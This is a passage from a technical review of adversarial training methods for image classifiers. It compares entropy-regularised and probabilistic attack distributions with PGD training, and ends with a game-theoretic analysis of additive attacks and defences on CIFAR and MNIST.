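A comparison with L2L, an earlier method, comes closer to testing a distribution against a single attack, because L2L also trains a generator but produces one perturbation per image. With the same classifier and generator designs, L2L reached 47.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while the two generator versions of the distributional method reached 51.3% and 51.2%. The true gap may be smaller than these roughly four points, because Dong and colleagues couldn't reproduce L2L's published results with its original settings and used their own instead.

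The basic version's extra computation might also explain some of its lead, since averaging five gradients gives a steadier attack. It can't explain the whole lead, because the generator versions are faster than PGD training and still beat it by more than 1.5 points.

The gain from the learned distribution is smaller than the difference between two runs of PGD training. The PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released scores 44.89% in the same test, 3.4 points below the one Dong and colleagues trained themselves. When Dong and colleagues improved their PGD training with early stopping and a well-chosen weight decay, the basic version's lead under 100-step PGD shrank to 0.8 points (55.0% against 54.2%). The generator versions led by 0.4 and 0.2 points.

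The gain recurs in other settings. Worst-case accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.4% to 75.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with a budget of 4/255. Adding the learned distribution to TRADES raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 54.2% on CIFAR-10. The basic version was also more accurate than PGD training, at 56.3% versus 54.4%, under an attack that estimates gradients from queries alone, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the difference.

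The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which Dong and colleagues varied only $\lambda$, training one of the generator versions with five values from 0 to 1. Higher values generally gave more entropy and more robustness, but robustness fell when $\lambda$ became too large. Moderate spread therefore seems to help a little, as long as the attack remains harmful.

### Distributions that are almost points

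Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, sample attacks from a similar density, but penalise distance from the original image instead of setting a hard limit:

$$p(x'|x) \propto \exp\left(L(\theta,x',y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\right)$$

A large $\gamma$ keeps the attack close to the image. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, they first replaced the penalty with one on the largest change to any pixel, but its gradient affects only one pixel at a time, and training failed to converge. They instead clipped the perturbation at the end of the attack.

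On CIFAR-10, their network had 57.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.8% for PGD training with early stopping. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, so this difference is too small to distinguish the two. The test also gives little evidence about whether spreading helps, because the attack is nearly deterministic apart from its random starting point. The sampler's noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.001 per pixel and step, which adds up to about 0.003 over ten steps, a tenth of the 8/255 budget.

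It is also a weaker attack than PGD. On their own network, 20 steps of it left 59.7% accuracy at 8/255 and 47.5% at 12/255, while PGD left 57.2% and 39.4%. Training on it still gave about as much robustness as PGD training, so the training attack doesn't have to find the worst perturbation.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, has even less randomness than its name suggests. Its attacker distribution is proportional to

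$$\exp\left(0.42\,L(\theta,x',y) - 0.3\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\right)$$

True samples from the attacker distribution would be unrecognisable, because the distance penalty alone allows each pixel to vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3, more than the range from black to white. The sampler behaves differently because it takes gradient steps of size 0.3 but adds noise of only 0.001, when the correct Langevin noise for that step size would be about 0.77.

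With so little noise, the sampler settles where the loss gradient and the distance penalty balance, at

$$\delta = \frac{0.42}{2\times 0.3}\,\nabla_x L = 0.7\,\nabla_x L$$

The effect of the random start shrinks by 18% per step and is gone after 100 steps, unless the loss curves enough to create several points where the attack can settle. The remaining noise is about 0.0014 per pixel. In practice, the network therefore trains on nearly one perturbation per image, whose length depends on how steep the loss is.

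### Robustness to most perturbations

Zhang and colleagues also pursue a different goal, probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution fails to fool the classifier. If one perturbation in a million changes the label of an image, probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.9999%, but worst-case robustness is zero because an attacker who searches may find that perturbation. The probabilistic measure suits a defender worried about camera noise, but it can be badly misleading when someone is trying to cause an error.

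Low average loss under random perturbations guarantees some probabilistic robustness. When a classifier gives a wrong label a higher probability than the right one, the right one has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. By Markov's inequality, the share of perturbations that fool the classifier is at most the average loss divided by $\ln 2$. An average loss of 0.069 guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least 90%. The central theorem of *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* states this bound in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence.

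The method samples high-loss images and then gives the most extreme ones less weight. In theory, each sample's weight is proportional to $e^{-0.42L}$, which exactly cancels the factor $e^{0.42L}$ in the attacker distribution and leaves only the random noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted gradient converges to the gradient for training on plain noise, so with exact sampling and weighting, the attack would use extra computation to get the same effect as noise.

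In the experiments they replace 0.42 in the weights with 0.001, because the larger value gave hard examples almost no weight. An image with a loss of 5 then has 99.5% of the weight of an image with no loss. The method therefore amounts to almost unweighted training on fairly mild attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Random perturbations, scale 0.1 | Random perturbations, scale 0.2 |
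|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

(The figures for random perturbations can exceed clean accuracy, so they apparently cover only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with.)

Compared with PGD training, the probabilistic method scores 3.6 points higher on large random perturbations and 13.3 points lower under PGD. The pattern is similar for a wide network on CIFAR-100, where robustness to large random perturbations rises from 59.0% to 67.1% and accuracy under PGD falls from 24.0% to 17.3%. Robustness to random perturbations does not guarantee robustness to PGD. The FGSM-trained network withstands 89% of the smaller random perturbations, yet PGD fools it on practically every image.

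The comparison doesn't include a network trained on plain noise, which would be the natural baseline because the theory leads to that kind of training. The random perturbations are also three to six times the 8/255 limit used to train the PGD network, which favours methods trained without that limit. With 100 samples per image, the test can't reliably detect failures that occur much less than 1% of the time.

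The weights seem to contribute little to the improvement, although removing them in an ablation lowered the wide network's score on large random perturbations from 67.1% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100. Removing them left a ResNet-18 unchanged at 59.8%. The weights differ by less than 1%, which can hardly explain a three-point change, so variation between runs seems more likely. Adding similar weights to FGSM training raised one network's accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 42.6% but left three others at or near zero. The one large gain looks like a run that happened to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

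### Who has to commit first

In a game between an attacker and a defender, how much randomising helps depends on who must commit first. Suppose there are two attacks and two classifiers, and each classifier resists a different attack. The loss is 0 if the classifier resists the attack and 2 if it doesn't. If the attacker commits first to a single attack, the defender picks the classifier that resists it, and the loss is 0. An attacker who instead chooses by tossing a fair coin causes an average loss of 1, whichever classifier the defender picks.

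White-box attacks reverse the order, because the attacker sees the finished classifier. The attacker then gains nothing from randomising, but the defender might. Announcing one classifier leads to a loss of 2, while choosing one at random for each input, after the attacker has submitted it, lowers the average loss to 1. This is an argument for a randomised classifier, not for training one fixed classifier on randomised attacks. Randomness is not a sufficient defence, though, since Athalye and colleagues broke a network that randomly switched off its units.

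*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) describes a case in which neither side needs to randomise. The classifier $f$ is fixed and gives a positive score to one class and a negative score to the other. The attacker adds a perturbation $a$ to each input and the defender adds a correction $d$, each of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. The defender must use the same correction for every input because it doesn't know the true label.

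The crucial assumption is that $f$ is close to a straight line around each input. With $s = \pm1$ for the sign of $f(x)$, the margin after both changes is

$$|f(x)| + s\,\nabla f(x)^\top a + s\,\nabla f(x)^\top d$$

The attack and the correction appear in separate terms, so the attacker's best choice doesn't depend on $d$. That choice is always a full step along the gradient, which is the Euclidean version of FGSM and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. The defender's best response is the correction that keeps the margin above zero for the largest share of inputs under this attack.

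Pal and Vidal call the defender's strategy randomised smoothing because it draws at random from all the corrections that protect this largest share. They also note that any one of these corrections does equally well. A random mixture of corrections can't protect more inputs on average than the best correction in it. For example, take two inputs with opposite labels, each 0.2 from a flat boundary, and let $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Shifting every input by 0.1 in one direction protects one of them, and shifting the other way protects the other. Choosing between the shifts by coin toss also protects one of the two on average.

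The strategies were tested on pairs of classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The correction raised average accuracy under the gradient attack from 53.3% to 71.2% on MNIST and from 47.4% to 67.4% on Fashion-MNIST. PGD is normally the stronger attack, but it did less damage than the single gradient step, leaving 71.9% accuracy on MNIST without the correction. This is probably because the test evaluates the linear approximation of the network, for which one step is already optimal.

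The equilibrium requires that no input is within $2\varepsilon$ of a place where the decision boundary bends. The result therefore justifies a single gradient step only where the classifier is close to linear, and FGSM-trained networks fail because they don't stay close to linear. It also applies only to a fixed classifier, not one that changes during training.

Balcan and colleagues identified a further problem that arises during training, where the attacker and defender keep reversing each other's moves. In the earlier one-feature example, an entropy-regularised attacker responds gradually to a change in the weight, whereas FGSM jumps from one end of the budget to the other. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the average attacked feature reaches zero when the weight is about 0.11, so training with small steps can settle there. But the classifier is still not robust at that weight, because the worst perturbation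 reverses the feature.
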